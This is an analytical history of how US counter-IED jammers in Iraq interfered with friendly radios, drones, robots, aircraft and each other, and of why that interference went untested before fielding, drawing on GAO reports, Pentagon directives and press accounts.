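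The jammers also stopped bombs, but these are as hard to count as the harm the jammers did. In March 2005, General Cody said that jammers had contributed to a 40 percent drop in IED casualties, *Army Snaps Up Jammers* reported. He was announcing a large purchase of jammers at the time, and the Army was also adding armour to its vehicles, so the jammers' share of the drop is unknown.

The change in the insurgents' methods is better evidence that the jammers worked. According to Atkinson, low-power triggers fell from a substantial majority of radio-controlled bombs in June 2004 to about 6 percent by the summer of 2005, as jammers designed against them spread. Insurgents were unlikely to give up cheap and convenient triggers that still worked. Because they moved to stronger transmitters and other frequencies, and later to wires and pressure plates, the figures show that the jammers worked against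 particular triggers but not how many lives they saved. The figures do make it unlikely that interference cancelled out the jammers' overall benefit.

There is even less evidence from other coalition forces. No British, Canadian or other allied inquest, inquiry or audit report linking a death or a loss of contact to a jammer has come to light. One may exist, since secrecy surrounded the jammers and American rules kept some information about the counter-bomb effort even from close allies. Allied forces did share the crowded airwaves. Atkinson mentions contingents that brought old Warsaw Pact electronics, and Government Executive reports that the Iraqi army's own devices added to the crowding in Baghdad.

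The clearest account of harm outside the American forces comes from AFCEA, which reports that the early jammers cut off mobile phones that Iraqi civilians relied on every day and left emergency workers, including Red Crescent ambulance crews, unable to use their communications. An ambulance crew could not turn off the jammer to talk, because it belonged to a passing convoy.

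## Jammers against other jammers, drones and robots

A voice radio blocked by a jammer stops working until the jammer moves away or someone switches the jammer off. A reactive jammer responds to the signals it receives, so two pieces of friendly equipment could disable each other even though each worked well alone.

### Warlock Green and Warlock Red

The clearest case involved two jammers that the Army used side by side. Warlock Green, a reactive jammer, took the constant signal of Warlock Red for an enemy's and answered it, and each cancelled the other. The name for this was a "deadly embrace", a term programmers use for two programs that each wait for the other and so never finish. The loop ran roughly like this:

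1. Red transmits constantly.
2. Green searches the spectrum and picks up Red's signal, which comes from a few metres away and is much stronger than a handset down the road.
3. Nothing in Green's programming marks the signal as friendly, so Green classes it as a threat and transmits against it.
4. Green pauses to check whether the threat has gone. Red is still transmitting, so Green starts again.

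An attacker usually presses the trigger button for a few seconds at most, and a reactive jammer can then go back to searching. Red's signal never stopped, so Green kept jamming it. Because Green was using its power on Red, a real trigger signal on another frequency could get through.

The effect on Red is harder to explain. Jamming does not stop a transmitter from working, and more noise on the same frequency would normally interfere further with the bomb's receiver. Red's signal may have had a pattern that disrupted a particular kind of receiver, and Green's signal may have distorted that pattern. Alternatively, Green's power may have entered Red's antenna and disturbed its amplifier.

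The Army used Green and Red together because they covered different bands, so it is also odd that Green reacted to Red. The bands may have overlapped at the edges. If they didn't, Red's stray noise could have spilled into Green's band, or Red's many frequencies could have combined in Green's receiver to create false signals.

To reveal the loop, testers would have had to switch on a Green and a Red together, close enough for one to affect the other. If each had been tested alone on a range, with a bomb receiver and someone pressing triggers, Green would have detected and jammed each signal, and Red would have blocked the triggers it was built to block. Adding ordinary phones and radios would probably not have exposed the problem, since few of them transmit continuously.

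The same company, EDO, made both models, and the Army ordered them together. The Army had wanted to stop buying Warlocks and move to Duke, a single jammer that would cover as much of the spectrum as possible and eventually replace the pair. According to Atkinson, Representative Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, held up $2 billion of the Army's money until the Army agreed to keep the Warlock line open. His staff director argued, reasonably, that Duke was unproven and that the Warlocks worked within their limits.

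Nobody seems to have published how often the loop occurred in Iraq. Admiral Macy told Atkinson that jammers "interfered with each other", and the Wilson Quarterly mentions devices that jammed other devices, but neither account shows how much of this interference involved Green and Red.

### Two "smart" systems

Lieutenant General Walter Buchanan, who commanded the US air forces in the region, described a similar problem to the trade magazine Aviation Week. He said a "smart system" for jamming bombs "found itself fighting with another smart electronic system", and the two locked on to each other "because of the lack of coordination".

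Buchanan's remarks come from Aviation Week's *Iraq's Electromagnetic Environment Is Polluted*, whose online copy is undated. The article had appeared by 5 January 2007, when the radio arts organisation Wave Farm reposted a summary of it from the military technology blog Defense Tech as *U.S. frequency jamming in Iraq* (2007). Buchanan therefore probably spoke in 2006 or earlier.

Buchanan named neither system, so it is unclear whether he meant the two Warlocks. Red was not "smart" in the sense of responding to what it received. If both of his systems listened before they transmitted, they could have kept triggering each other without a constant signal. For example, a taxi driver's cordless phone might set off one reactive jammer, and a second would detect that jammer's transmission and transmit in response. When the first paused to search, it would detect the second and transmit again. This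 could continue after the driver hung up, and a technician who arrived a minute later would find no trace of the original call.

Each jammer could be programmed to ignore the other's signal, but it might then also ignore a trigger that resembles that signal. Engineers later eased the Green and Red loop by having the jammers take turns. In a second report, Aviation Week's *Electronic warfare systems need more coordination, general says*, Buchanan warned that the risk of electronic fratricide would rise as such systems became more numerous and sophisticated.

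### Jamming aircraft and bomb squads

The US military also jammed from the air. Compass Call is a C-130 transport plane that the Air Force converted to jam enemy communications, and the EA-6B Prowler is a smaller Navy jet with a similar role. According to Wave Farm, both could jam radio and mobile phone traffic for miles around and disrupt the jammers that bomb squads used to protect themselves. The squads around Baghdad therefore occasionally stopped work and went back to their bunks.

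A bomb squad depends on its jammer more than a passing convoy does, because its members may spend a long time next to a bomb while the person who planted it may be watching. If they have to wait for an aircraft to leave, the bomb stays in the road and other soldiers must guard it. OODA Loop, a security news site that carried the opening of the Aviation Week article, lists danger to bomb-disposal teams among senior officials' concerns, along with interference with airport radars and delays in finding insurgents' communication networks.

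A vehicle's signal weakens quickly as it drives away from a ground jammer, but an aircraft can affect jammers over a wide area because it is about equally far from everything beneath it. With invented values, the signal from a 5,000 W transmitter 10 km overhead is twice as strong at a ground jammer's antenna as the signal from a 1 W handset 200 m away. At a jammer 5 km to one side, the aircraft's signal is still 80 percent as strong. It could mask a trigger signal from every reactive jammer in a large part of a city, or make them all transmit in response.

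StrategyPage (2006) reported that Air Force and Navy planes could do the same job as Warlock over a wider area, and that commanders often used them to block bomb triggers while troops were fighting. However, a crew sent to disrupt insurgents' phone calls would choose its frequencies for that purpose and might leave a trigger's frequency unjammed, so a squad might still need its own jammer.

Atkinson reports that Prowler flights set off bombs early, a practice called "burning the route". These flights were a greater danger to a squad kneeling beside one of the bombs. Buchanan said that his forces coordinated their jamming when they knew people were near IEDs, "so that we don't unintentionally set them off". This precaution shows that commanders took the danger seriously, though Buchanan described no case in which jamming had set off a bomb near people.

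A reporter who had seen Prowlers at Bagram in Afghanistan in the spring of 2004 wrote in *banging trons in the open* (2007) that commanders had asked journalists not to report the aircraft's use against bombs, and that the journalists had complied. StrategyPage published the main point in April 2006, though the reporter thought the story had only just become public in June 2007.

### Raven drones and bomb-disposal robots

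A Raven is a small drone that soldiers launch by hand to look over the next hill or along a road. In early 2006, the reporter David Axe wrote in *Warlocks Magic Everywhere* that Warlock "wreaks havoc" on the Raven. Atkinson reports that jammers increasingly disrupted the radio links to unmanned aircraft as more of them arrived.

A remotely flown drone needs one radio link for commands and another for video. Neither Axe nor Atkinson specifies which one failed. The near-far effect suggests the video link would often fail first, because a patrol's video receiver is close to its own jammer. Suppose the drone and its ground station both transmit 1 W over a distance of 2 km, and the jammer spills 1 mW into each channel. If the jammer is 10 m from the video receiver, the video signal arrives 16 dB weaker than the interference. If the drone is 300 m from the jammer, the commands reach it about 13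 dB stronger than the interference. The operator could still steer the drone but would get no video. If the jammer put 1 W into the command channel, he would lose control as well.

Bomb squads use ground robots to inspect suspicious objects, and sometimes to destroy them, without sending a person. In *Soldiers, Marines Team Up in ‘Trailblazer’ Patrols*, Axe (2006) described engineers in western Iraq who were refining small robots for this work while patrols travelled inside their jammers' "bubbles". There is less published detail about jammed robots than about jammed drones, but the problem is, if anything, harder to avoid with robots. Once a robot reaches a bomb, both are the same distance from the jammer, so a jammer powerful enough to block the bomb's trigger may also block the robot's commands. Moving the jammer farther away weakens its effect on both. The squad needs a robot with a control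 frequency that the jammer doesn't block, or one that it can steer through a cable.

If the robot stops beside the bomb, the squad can switch off the jammer to get the robot moving again, but the bomb can then receive its trigger signal. Someone may have to walk up to the bomb if the jammer stays on.

Remote control sometimes failed for reasons other than jamming. The military also tried Forerunner, an unmanned vehicle that carried counter-IED equipment while soldiers steered it from a Humvee behind. It "simply did not work", according to a JIEDDO document that Atkinson quotes. He blames sluggish controls and the motion sickness that some operators got from watching a television screen as the Humvee bounced. Interference can also make controls sluggish by causing commands to be lost, but he doesn't mention it.

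### The Predator at Balad and the crowded spectrum

Buchanan said a Predator, a much larger drone than the Raven, risked losing its ground control link once it was 35 miles (56 km) from Balad, the main US air base in Iraq. In Afghanistan, the distance was 120 miles (193 km). He blamed a crowded spectrum in which all the communication systems used similar bands. He listed jammers as one of the causes of the crowding, along with data links and "all the radios we have out there".

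In free space, a signal is about 12 times as strong at 35 miles as at 120, so if the equipment was the same in both countries, the noise and interference on the link were about 12 times (11 dB) as strong in Iraq. Terrain probably doesn't explain the shorter range in Iraq, because Afghanistan's mountains are more likely to block a signal than the flat country around Balad.

Many weak transmitters together can raise the noise by 11 dB. If 1,100 of them each added 1 percent of the noise found in Afghanistan, the total would be 12 times the Afghan level, and the range would fall from 120 miles to about 35. Switching off any one transmitter would extend the range by less than 25 m, so a search for a single culprit would fail. Crews could also fly a Predator by satellite, so they would not necessarily lose the aircraft if the ground link failed.

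Iraq had an unusual number of transmitters. Atkinson writes that the invasion and then looters had destroyed most of its telephone lines, and 27 million Iraqis relied on unregulated mobile phones, walkie-talkies and long-range cordless phones. About 150,000 coalition troops added their own equipment. An Army analysis found that American forces struggled to manage 82,000 radio frequencies. Colonel Buckhout said that soldiers shared the spectrum with Iraqi parents calling a taxi to take a sick child to hospital, and called them all "legitimate users" (Kruzel 2007, *Army Upgrades Its Electronic Warfare Training*).

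Duke had trouble with the same crowding. It reached the field in February 2006, and by late spring its problems in Iraq were so serious that officials considered scrapping it. "It was looking like a turkey," a senior Pentagon official told Atkinson. Duke had to pick out trigger signals from Baghdad's background electronic noise, which varied by neighbourhood, season and time of day. An Army logistician admitted that nobody had mapped this noise beforehand. The Pentagon spent millions of dollars trying to reproduce it in laboratories and at a proving ground in Arizona. Duke later became valued equipment.

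The F-22 fighter had not yet gone to Iraq, but General Ronald Keys, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that the density of American and allied transmitters there could overwhelm its sensitive surveillance equipment, according to Aviation Week's *Baghdad's Environment Threatens F-22*.

### One device, a pair or the whole environment

When one jammer blocks a drone, switching off that jammer solves the problem, and anyone who knows the jammer's frequencies and power can predict the interference. Iraqis also learned to predict it. StrategyPage reported in August 2006 that they had found their mobile phones tended to lose service when an American convoy approached. More kinds of device failed as Warlock covered more frequencies.

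When two devices lock on to each other, switching off either one ends the loop, and both may work normally with other devices. In a crowded spectrum, switching off a single device may make no noticeable difference. The table separates these two kinds of cases.

| Interaction | What it took | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Warlock and Raven drones | One jammer | Which radio link failed |
| Jammers and bomb-disposal robots | One jammer | How often it happened |
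| Convoys and Iraqi mobile phones | One jammer | How long each loss of service lasted |
| Warlock Green and Warlock Red | A pair | How often it happened |
| Buchanan's two "smart" systems | A pair | Which systems they were |
| Jamming aircraft and bomb squads' jammers | A pair | Whether the aircraft hid triggers or drew a response |
| The Predator's short range at Balad | The whole environment | How much of the interference came from jammers |
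| Duke's early trouble in Iraq | The whole environment | Whether design faults contributed |
| The threat to the F-22's sensors | The whole environment | It was a forecast |

The aircraft are the hardest to classify. A strong enough signal from above might disrupt many kinds of equipment, in which case the problem would lie with the aircraft alone. The table pairs the aircraft with the bomb squads' jammers because those jammers were probably reactive, since an active jammer would have kept transmitting regardless.

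Some failures require a particular combination of signals, possibly from more than two devices. StrategyPage reports that in 2008 an Indonesian Su-30 fighter gave a false radar warning, which Russian technicians traced to the use of a certain combination of its other electronics. The site also claims that combinations of airborne jammer frequencies could make Patriot missiles launch by themselves during the 1990–91 campaign to liberate Kuwait. It gives no source, so the claim deserves caution.

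The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of devices. The 14 types of jammer in Iraq in early 2006 could form 91 pairs of different types, or 105 counting pairs of the same type, and 364 groups of three different types. If each type had three sets of settings in use, there would be 42 versions and 861 pairs of different versions. Those figures leave out every radio, drone, robot and aircraft, and each new set of settings e-mailed to the units would have added more pairs to test.

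## Why interference was not examined before fielding

In March 2003 the Army was taking only five jammers, all of one model, into Iraq, and a few technicians could have tested that model beside the most common radios in a few days. No public source describes such a test before the spring of 2004. By 2006 there were too many combinations of jammer, setting and radio in Iraq for anyone to test them all.

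### How many trials it would have taken

Suppose a trial means switching on one jammer beside one radio, or beside one other jammer, and checking whether both still work. One jammer against three common radios takes three trials. With n types of jammer and r types of radio, the number of trials is

n × r + n(n − 1) / 2

The first term counts every pairing of a jammer with a radio, and the second counts every pair of different jammers. The table assumes 20 types of radio.

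| Types of jammer | Trials with radios | Trials with other jammers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 14 | 280 | 91 | 371 |

A team that finishes two trials a day, five days a week, needs a day and a half for the three trials, two weeks for the first 20, and about 37 weeks for all 371. If the Army changes the settings on all 14 jammers once a month, the team completes only about 43 of the 371 trials before it has to start again.

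Each new jammer adds little work if testers have kept up with the earlier ones. The first jammer takes 20 trials and the fourteenth takes 33. Testing became unmanageable because a backlog of trials built up while the Army and Marine Corps kept buying new types.

Repairs were also cheapest at the start. At an invented price of $1,000 per jammer, fitting a filter would have cost $5,000 in March 2003 and $4.2 million by the summer of 2005, when technicians would also have had to take jammers off vehicles that were out on patrol. Many faults can turn up after a purchase. According to the GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009), the CVRJ, a later jammer, needed at least 20 proposals for design changes after the Pentagon had awarded the contract, including one to stop it from interfering with the vehicle's GPS.

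Simple trials would have caught the failures that affected crews most directly. A jammer that silences a radio in the same vehicle in Iraq will usually also silence it in a car park in New Jersey. Once the Army had both Warlock Green and Warlock Red, one trial of the two together would probably have exposed the loop in which each cancelled the other. Such trials would have missed jamming from aircraft, most of the interference from Iraqi telephones and any fault that occurred only with three devices running at once.

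### The rules already in force

The Pentagon knew about this kind of interference before the war. The GAO's *Defense Spectrum Management* (2001) described an aircraft in the Balkans whose engine shut down when the aircraft began jamming. Under new Pentagon rules from October 2000, the manager of every acquisition programme had to make equipment compatible with other electronics and address frequency problems at each major decision point.

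The Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) and Command and Control Warfare (C2W) Countermeasures* (1992), an older directive specific to electronic warfare, bound all the services. It required officials to evaluate possible interference between US and allied systems "before production of U.S. systems". It also required services to commit to joint designs where they had the same need and could save by buying together. The directive was in force when the Army bought the Warlocks, since the Department of Defense (2014) did not cancel it until March 2014.

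The directive did not exempt urgent purchases. Its only provision on "quick reaction capability programs", the fast route for new equipment, made the undersecretary for acquisition responsible for reviewing and approving them. A second directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Electromagnetic Environmental Effects (E3) Program* (2004), took effect on 8 September that year, four months before the Army ordered 1,440 more Warlocks. It replaced a compatibility directive from 1990, applied to every part of the department, and gave "built-in design compatibility" priority over later remedies. It also had no exemption for urgent purchases.

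No waiver for the jammers has come to light, though a classified one may exist. The "rapid acquisition authority" that Rumsfeld granted in April 2005 covered a jammer for soldiers on foot and came two years after the first Warlock Greens went to Iraq, so it was not a waiver for those earlier jammers.

The 2004 directive left commanders some room for judgement. It prohibited "unacceptable mission degradation", so a commander could argue that losing a radio was acceptable if the jammer stopped bombs. But someone would have had to measure the loss before a commander could make that decision.

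The Pentagon also had a procedure called spectrum certification. A programme office describes its transmitter on a form, and specialists check whether the frequencies are available, whether the design meets the standards for its band and how well it is likely to work near other equipment. Policy required certification before the Pentagon signed a contract for full-scale development or production. The procedure suited jammers badly, because they deliberately transmit on frequencies that other devices use, but people who knew what else was on those frequencies would at least have seen the design.

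Programme managers often disregarded the procedure. The GAO's *Spectrum Management in Defense Acquisitions* (2003), published about six weeks after the invasion of Iraq, found that most programmes sought spectrum advice late and that some fielded equipment without certification. One example was a bomb-disposal robot that reached its users with "significant limitations" and later had to be reconfigured. Some managers did not know about the requirement, the guidance was unclear, and the requirement was not enforced effectively. Managers also had a financial reason to press on, since their programmes had to pass the next milestone to receive more money.

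These findings weaken the argument that wartime urgency caused the omission. The B-2 bomber's radar was unrelated to the emergency in Iraq, yet the Air Force had to redesign it because it was likely to interfere with the main users of its frequency band. An office that bought jammers without checking their effect on radios acted much as other Pentagon offices did in peacetime.

The Pentagon accepted the auditors' findings but replied that a programme should be able to pass a milestone without certification. The GAO suggested allowing waivers for good cause if each included a plan to reduce the risk and a deadline for compliance. Under such a waiver, the Army could have sent the first Warlock jammers at once and promised to complete the radio trials within a set period, such as 60 days.

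According to the GAO, the rules became stricter in June 2004, requiring anyone developing or buying radio equipment to state in writing, as early as possible in the technology development phase, that there was reasonable assurance the equipment could get the spectrum it needed. Warlock Green was long past that phase. The rules applied to it, but as an adapted Shortstop it had gone into use mostly without passing through the milestones where compliance was checked.

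### Abizaid's "51 percent solution"

The GAO counted 22 IED incidents in Iraq in June 2003 and more than 600 in June 2004. That August, General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, told his subordinates that he would accept any new device or technique that was more likely than not to work. This became known as the "51 percent solution". Atkinson reports that Abizaid told Brigadier General Joseph Votel, who ran the Joint IED Task Force, that Iraq was "the greatest testing ground in the world".

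Abizaid's standard may have influenced the 2005 purchases, but it can't explain the earlier ones. Warlock Green had been in Iraq for 17 months by then, and Warlock Red was already arriving.

The standard also covered only whether a device worked, not how it might affect other equipment. Suppose a jammer has a 51 percent chance of preventing ten casualties a year in a brigade and otherwise prevents none. It prevents about five a year on average, so if the resulting loss of radio contact causes six, the brigade is better off without the jammer, even though it meets Abizaid's standard. These numbers are invented, and the real balance was probably much more favourable to the jammers, but nobody could calculate it without measuring the interference.

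Iraq was also a poor place to test a jammer's effect on radios. To learn from a failure, somebody had to record the jammer, its settings, the radio beside it and the distance between their antennas. The GAO found that units often received counter-bomb equipment without training or instructions. They could report that something was wrong, but seldom which combination of devices had caused it.

The Pentagon was able to organise a careful field experiment during this emergency. From late August to mid-November 2004, in an operation called IED Blitz, it watched 20 km of road near Balad with satellites, U-2 spy planes and drones to see whether they could spot people planting bombs. Atkinson puts the estimated cost at $3 million or more. Over that period 44 bombs exploded there or were found by soldiers on the ground, and an Air Force officer could not say that aerial surveillance had detected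 any of them. The Pentagon could also have spared some technicians, a Warlock and three radios for a week to test for interference.

### Congress and the quarrel over Duke

Members of Congress and their staff pressed Votel to move faster and take more chances. A senior Senate aide told Atkinson that Votel had repeatedly heard, "We're going to have lots of failures. That's okay." A scientist recalled that Congress wanted the task force to be "extremely risk tolerant" and to pay for overlapping projects, including several jammers.

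Buying several designs made sense if the main danger was that one would fail to stop bombs, because troops could then use another. But every additional jammer also had to work alongside all the others, so buying several designs increased the risk of interference.

The task force made a similar mistake with armoured suits for Humvee turret gunners, spending $9.4 million on 728 that proved too hot to wear. Engineers added cooling units from helicopters and plugged them into the Humvees, where they "fried the vehicle alternators", an Army colonel told Atkinson. "We hadn't thought this through," he said. Like the jammers' interference, this fault appeared only when soldiers used the new equipment with what they already had.

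The dispute over replacing Warlock with Duke shows what worried people at the end of 2004. The Army notified manufacturers on 1 December. Within days, EDO signalled that it would lay off workers, and Representative Hunter then held up the Army's money. His staff director, Robert Simmons, told Votel that early tests had shown problems with Duke.

General Cody took the dispute to Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, who agreed to keep Warlock in production. The Army then ordered 1,440 more for $56 million on 13 January 2005. Atkinson does not mention interference with radios, or between the two Warlocks, in his account of the dispute.

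Votel's plan for a single common jammer would eventually have left fewer combinations to test, so Hunter's intervention probably prolonged the interference. But the first Dukes did not reach troops until February 2006, and ending Warlock production in December 2004 would have left troops without those 1,440 jammers in the meantime. Simmons's doubts about Duke also proved justified when it struggled in Baghdad. The Army had sent Warlock Green to Iraq more than a year earlier, so Congress did not cause the original failure to test it.

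The evidence of pressure against testing is better for 2006. Hunter was then urging the Pentagon to field a backpack jammer, and an aide at the Army's proving ground in Yuma, Arizona, told him that "163 more iterations of the tests" remained. According to Atkinson, Hunter accused Montgomery Meigs, the head of JIEDDO, of "the slows" and of keeping equipment from troops. Meigs answered that the jammer was not ready and that problems with Duke had disrupted the test schedule. At two trials a day, 163 more would have taken over 16 weeks, so Hunter's impatience is understandable. But he had reason to know the risks of skipping them, because the GAO had addressed its 2003 report on spectrum problems to him and three other committee leaders.

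### Separate buyers

The services bought jammers separately, although under the 1992 directive they should have looked for joint designs. According to the GAO, coordination between the Army and the Marine Corps on jammers was ad hoc and generally took place only in Iraq, where commanders tried to solve problems after the equipment had arrived. The Army's original IED task force had a budget of $20 million and no authority over the other services.

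The speed of development encouraged this pattern. In 2004 the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which bought technology outside the usual process, had a firm in New Mexico build 13 prototypes of another vehicle jammer in six weeks for $350,000. At the pace assumed above, a test team could have completed 60 trials in that time. Atkinson does not say whether anyone tested the prototypes beside a Warlock.

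In the second half of 2005, the Army waited for Duke, a reactive jammer, while the Marines bought 1,000 Chameleons, an active model that a retired Navy captain described as "blasting away". This again combined constant and reactive jamming, which had caused trouble between Warlock Red and Warlock Green. The Marines bought their own jammers because they were losing many people to high-powered radio-controlled bombs in Anbar province, and some officers feared that the Army would take the best jammers first. Admiral Macy told Atkinson that rivalry was only part of the problem, because "no one could make stuff fast enough".

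The services bought their jammers separately, which helps explain why one service's jammers interfered with another's. It does not explain why Green and Red interfered with each other, since the Army bought both from EDO, or why jammers blocked radios that the Army had owned for years.

### The Army's lost skill

*Electronic Warfare and Organizational Encopresis* (King, 2019) traces how the Army lost its ability to fight with radio signals. King, an Army intelligence officer, largely blamed his own branch, which was responsible for electronic warfare from 1955 to 2005. In the 1980s the Army had electronic warfare units and a truck-mounted jammer called Trafficjam. After the Cold War it cut those units and came to rely on Air Force aircraft. It retired Trafficjam in the early 2000s, and its newer Prophet system could listen to enemy radios but not jam them.

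Officers and scientists interviewed by Atkinson gave much the same account. An Army scientist said that by early 2005 "the Army didn't have the competency" to deal with the radio spectrum. Votel, who had to explain jamming to congressional staff, called himself "a C student on this". His staff was mostly contractors and officers on loan for a few months, which left little time to learn.

The Army also had planning habits left over from the Cold War. Dakota Wood, a defence analyst, told Urgent Communications that planners then usually thought about frequencies in terms of their own force, and had a good idea of the equipment an enemy such as the Soviet Union would use. Assigning a separate channel to every friendly radio works reasonably well under those conditions, but it offers much less protection from a jammer that must cover the frequencies of any device an insurgent can buy in a market.

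The Army still had some of its experts. Its engineers turned Shortstop into Warlock Green, and others at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey worked out the concepts behind Duke. The testers who studied Warlock Red found the interference and suggested a way to reduce it. But the Army lacked people in its combat units who could act on such findings, and perhaps people in its buying offices who would think to ask for them before placing an order.

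### Secrecy and the unmapped airwaves

According to Atkinson, American limits on sharing secrets made it difficult for Votel's staff to use Britain's decades of experience with roadside bombs in Northern Ireland. Secrecy may also have kept the Army's own test results from soldiers who needed them, although no source proves this.

Secrecy did much less to keep the jammers' frequencies from the enemy. A bomb-maker with a simple spectrum analyser, an instrument that displays nearby radio signals, could see which frequency range a jammer was using. The effect of secrecy on the Americans is still hard to judge because the public record is limited. For instance, the DoD Office of Inspector General's audit of the jammer programme, *Counter Radio-Controlled Improvised Explosive Device Electronic Warfare (CREW) Program* (2010), is classified.

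The lack of a survey of Baghdad's airwaves helps explain Duke's early trouble, but a survey would have done little to prevent interference with the radios in the Humvees. The Army chose those radios, knew their frequencies and had plenty of them in the United States, so testers could have tried one beside a Warlock without a survey.

### Not tested, tested late or accepted

The failures differ in what the Army knew and when it knew it. The first two rows of the table are provisional because the dates of the Warlock test and of Red's arrival come from press accounts.

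| Combination | What is known about testing | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Warlock Green and friendly radios | Reported test about a year after Green reached Iraq | Tested late, if the test included Green |
| Warlock Red and friendly radios | Reported test shortly before most Reds arrived | Known, and perhaps accepted |
| Warlock Green and Warlock Red | No known trial of the pair before soldiers used both | Apparently not tested |
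| Army and Marine Corps jammers | Coordination generally only in Iraq | Apparently not tested before fielding |
| Duke and Baghdad's radio noise | Tests delayed Duke, but nobody had mapped the noise | Tested in the wrong conditions |

Warlock Red is the hardest to classify. The Army's testers knew that it blocked three radios, and the Army then bought 720 more. This was an accepted risk only if someone with authority over the purchase saw the result and decided that the protection was worth the interference. Cody or Wolfowitz may have done so, but there is no public evidence that either did. It is at least as likely that the finding never reached senior officials, who were arguing about factories and frequency coverage.

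### The case for fielding first

Stu Timerman, the Army's spectrum chief, defended the early jammers by saying that soldiers were "getting killed left and right". "We needed to get something in the field," he told Urgent Communications. In some areas of Iraq, 80 percent or more of roadside bombs had radio triggers, according to Atkinson. A long delay would have left troops exposed to a weapon the Army already had some means of stopping.

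The best public evidence for his argument is that the share of radio-controlled bombs using low-power triggers fell from a substantial majority to about 6 percent in roughly a year.

The number of low-power bombs probably fell along with their share, although the share could also have fallen because insurgents added many more bombs of other kinds. Suppose half of the roughly 600 IED incidents in June 2004 involved radio-controlled bombs, and 60 percent of those had low-power triggers. That makes 180 low-power bombs. If insurgents had still been using 180 a month a year later, when the low-power share was only 6 percent, they would have been using 3,000 radio-controlled bombs a month in total. The GAO's monthly counts of IED incidents of every kind stayed below 1,500 that summer, so on these assumptions the number of low-power bombs must have fallen by at least half.

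The jammers had less effect on the bombing campaign as a whole. By the autumn of 2007, radio-controlled bombs had fallen to 10 percent of all IEDs in Iraq, but bombs set off by a simple wire had risen to 40 percent, and more than a quarter were set off by their victims. American commanders had wanted to drive bombers "back on the wire" and largely succeeded, but Atkinson counted 20,781 roadside bomb attacks in the first seven months of 2007 and concluded that the threat had barely diminished.

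Some of the bombs that replaced radio-triggered ones were deadlier. Explosively formed penetrators, which fire a slug of copper through armour, often used an infrared sensor that radio jammers could not affect. They made up about 3 percent of roadside bombs but caused 17 percent of American bomb deaths. Nobody knows how many of these attacks would have happened without jamming, or how many more soldiers would have died if the cheap radio triggers had kept working.

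Timerman's defence therefore justifies sending jammers to Iraq before engineers had finished testing them, but not waiting a year to test them beside a radio. Those tests need not have delayed any shipments, because the Army could have kept one of its first jammers in the United States and run the trials while the others were in use. It could then have sent the crews a page of instructions on where to put the jammer and how to call for help while it was on.

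## The attempt to fix the interference, 2006–2011

From 2006 the Pentagon tried to stop the jammers from interfering with friendly radios and each other. It sent specialists to Iraq, changed the jammers and how they were managed, trained soldiers and paid for planning software, each to address a different fault.

| Remedy | Fault it addressed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Navy specialists in Army units | Units did not know how to set up their jammers | April 2006 |
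| Frequency planning in each unit | Jammers and radios used the same frequencies | By March 2007 |
| Turn-taking between jammers | Warlock Green and Warlock Red disabled each other | Not public |
| Combined Warlock unit | Green and Red were separate boxes | Not public |
| Navy as coordinator of all jammers | The services bought different designs separately | Early 2006 |
| Army courses and spectrum managers | The Army depended on borrowed experts | From October 2006 |
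| Planning software | Planning by hand was too slow for moving convoys | Autumn 2007 |
| JCREW 3.3 | Troops on foot, vehicles and bases needed different jammers | Production approved in late 2014 |

### Navy specialists and frequency planning

Captain David Harrison, a naval officer, spent the winter of 2005–06 in Baghdad working out how to fix the jammers. He reported that troops needed people beside them who understood electronic warfare. Meigs, the head of JIEDDO, returned from Baghdad in early February with the same view. Harrison and Colonel Kevin Lutz, who commanded the counter-bomb brigade in Iraq, calculated that the force needed nearly 300 electronic warfare officers.

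The Navy agreed to provide them. The first 33, about a ninth of the total, reached Baghdad on 15 April 2006 after brief training at a naval air station in Washington state. They included submariners, aviators and engineers. Atkinson writes that hundreds more followed and that they had an immediate effect, because soldiers now had someone to adjust the jammers and antennas and advise on their use.

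The specialists also taught soldiers to plan frequencies so that jammers and radios could operate at the same time, according to Route Fifty. In outline, a planner lists the frequencies that the unit's radios and jammers use. Where these overlap, the planner can move the radio to another channel or leave a gap in the jamming. Moving the radio is usually better, since a bomb might receive its signal through the gap.

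In the invented example of a jammer 3 m from a radio, moving the radio off the jammed channel raises its range from less than 7 m to about 210 m. The crew could then talk to much of its convoy again, but not to a headquarters 5 km away.

Planning was less useful for other equipment. A crew cannot move GPS to a free channel, because the satellites transmit on fixed frequencies. Changing channels also does not help if a nearby jammer is overloading the radio's first amplifier.

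### Taking turns in milliseconds

Frequency planning could not stop Green from responding to Red's constant signal, so engineers devised a protocol in which one jammer fell silent for some milliseconds while the other transmitted. If Green searched and transmitted only while Red was silent, it no longer detected Red's signal or mistook it for a threat.

The two jammers had to keep their clocks closely synchronized. If they took turns of 5 milliseconds each and their clocks differed by one part in a million, the clocks would drift apart by 3.6 milliseconds an hour, and in less than an hour and a half both jammers would be transmitting at once. They would need a cable between them or some other way to reset their clocks.

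The Army also obtained a unit that combined the two Warlocks. A single box can run both jammers from one clock, which makes it much easier for them to take turns, but no public description confirms that this unit worked that way.

Taking turns worked better for two jammers than for many. If all 14 types in Iraq had shared one timetable equally, each could have transmitted only 7 percent of the time. Taking turns also did little to reduce interference with radios. While Green and Red alternated, one of them was always allowed to transmit, so a radio that both disturbed had no guaranteed quiet period.

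### A single manager and new Army specialists

The Navy was already coordinating all the jammers when a Pentagon directive made it the single manager for ground-based jammer technology in June 2007. One service could now check a new jammer against other jammers before anyone bought it in large numbers.

In October 2009 the GAO still found that neither JIEDDO nor the services had a full view of the Pentagon's counter-bomb projects. That finding covered much more than jammers, so it is weak evidence about the Navy's work. The number of designs in use is a better measure. *Defeat IED Mission Expands to Defensive Electronic Attack (DEA)*, a September 2015 article by Haystead, names five Army models, two of which the Marines were also using. Five models form 10 pairs, compared with 91 for the 14 types in use in early 2006. The reduction would have made compatibility testing far easier, though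 the end of the large deployments may also have helped take older models out of use.

By November 2013, the Navy had handed over most of its responsibility to the Army. Even so, the Lexington Institute, a think tank, complained that there was "no unifying strategy or architecture", because the Army was upgrading Duke while the Navy developed its own jammer.

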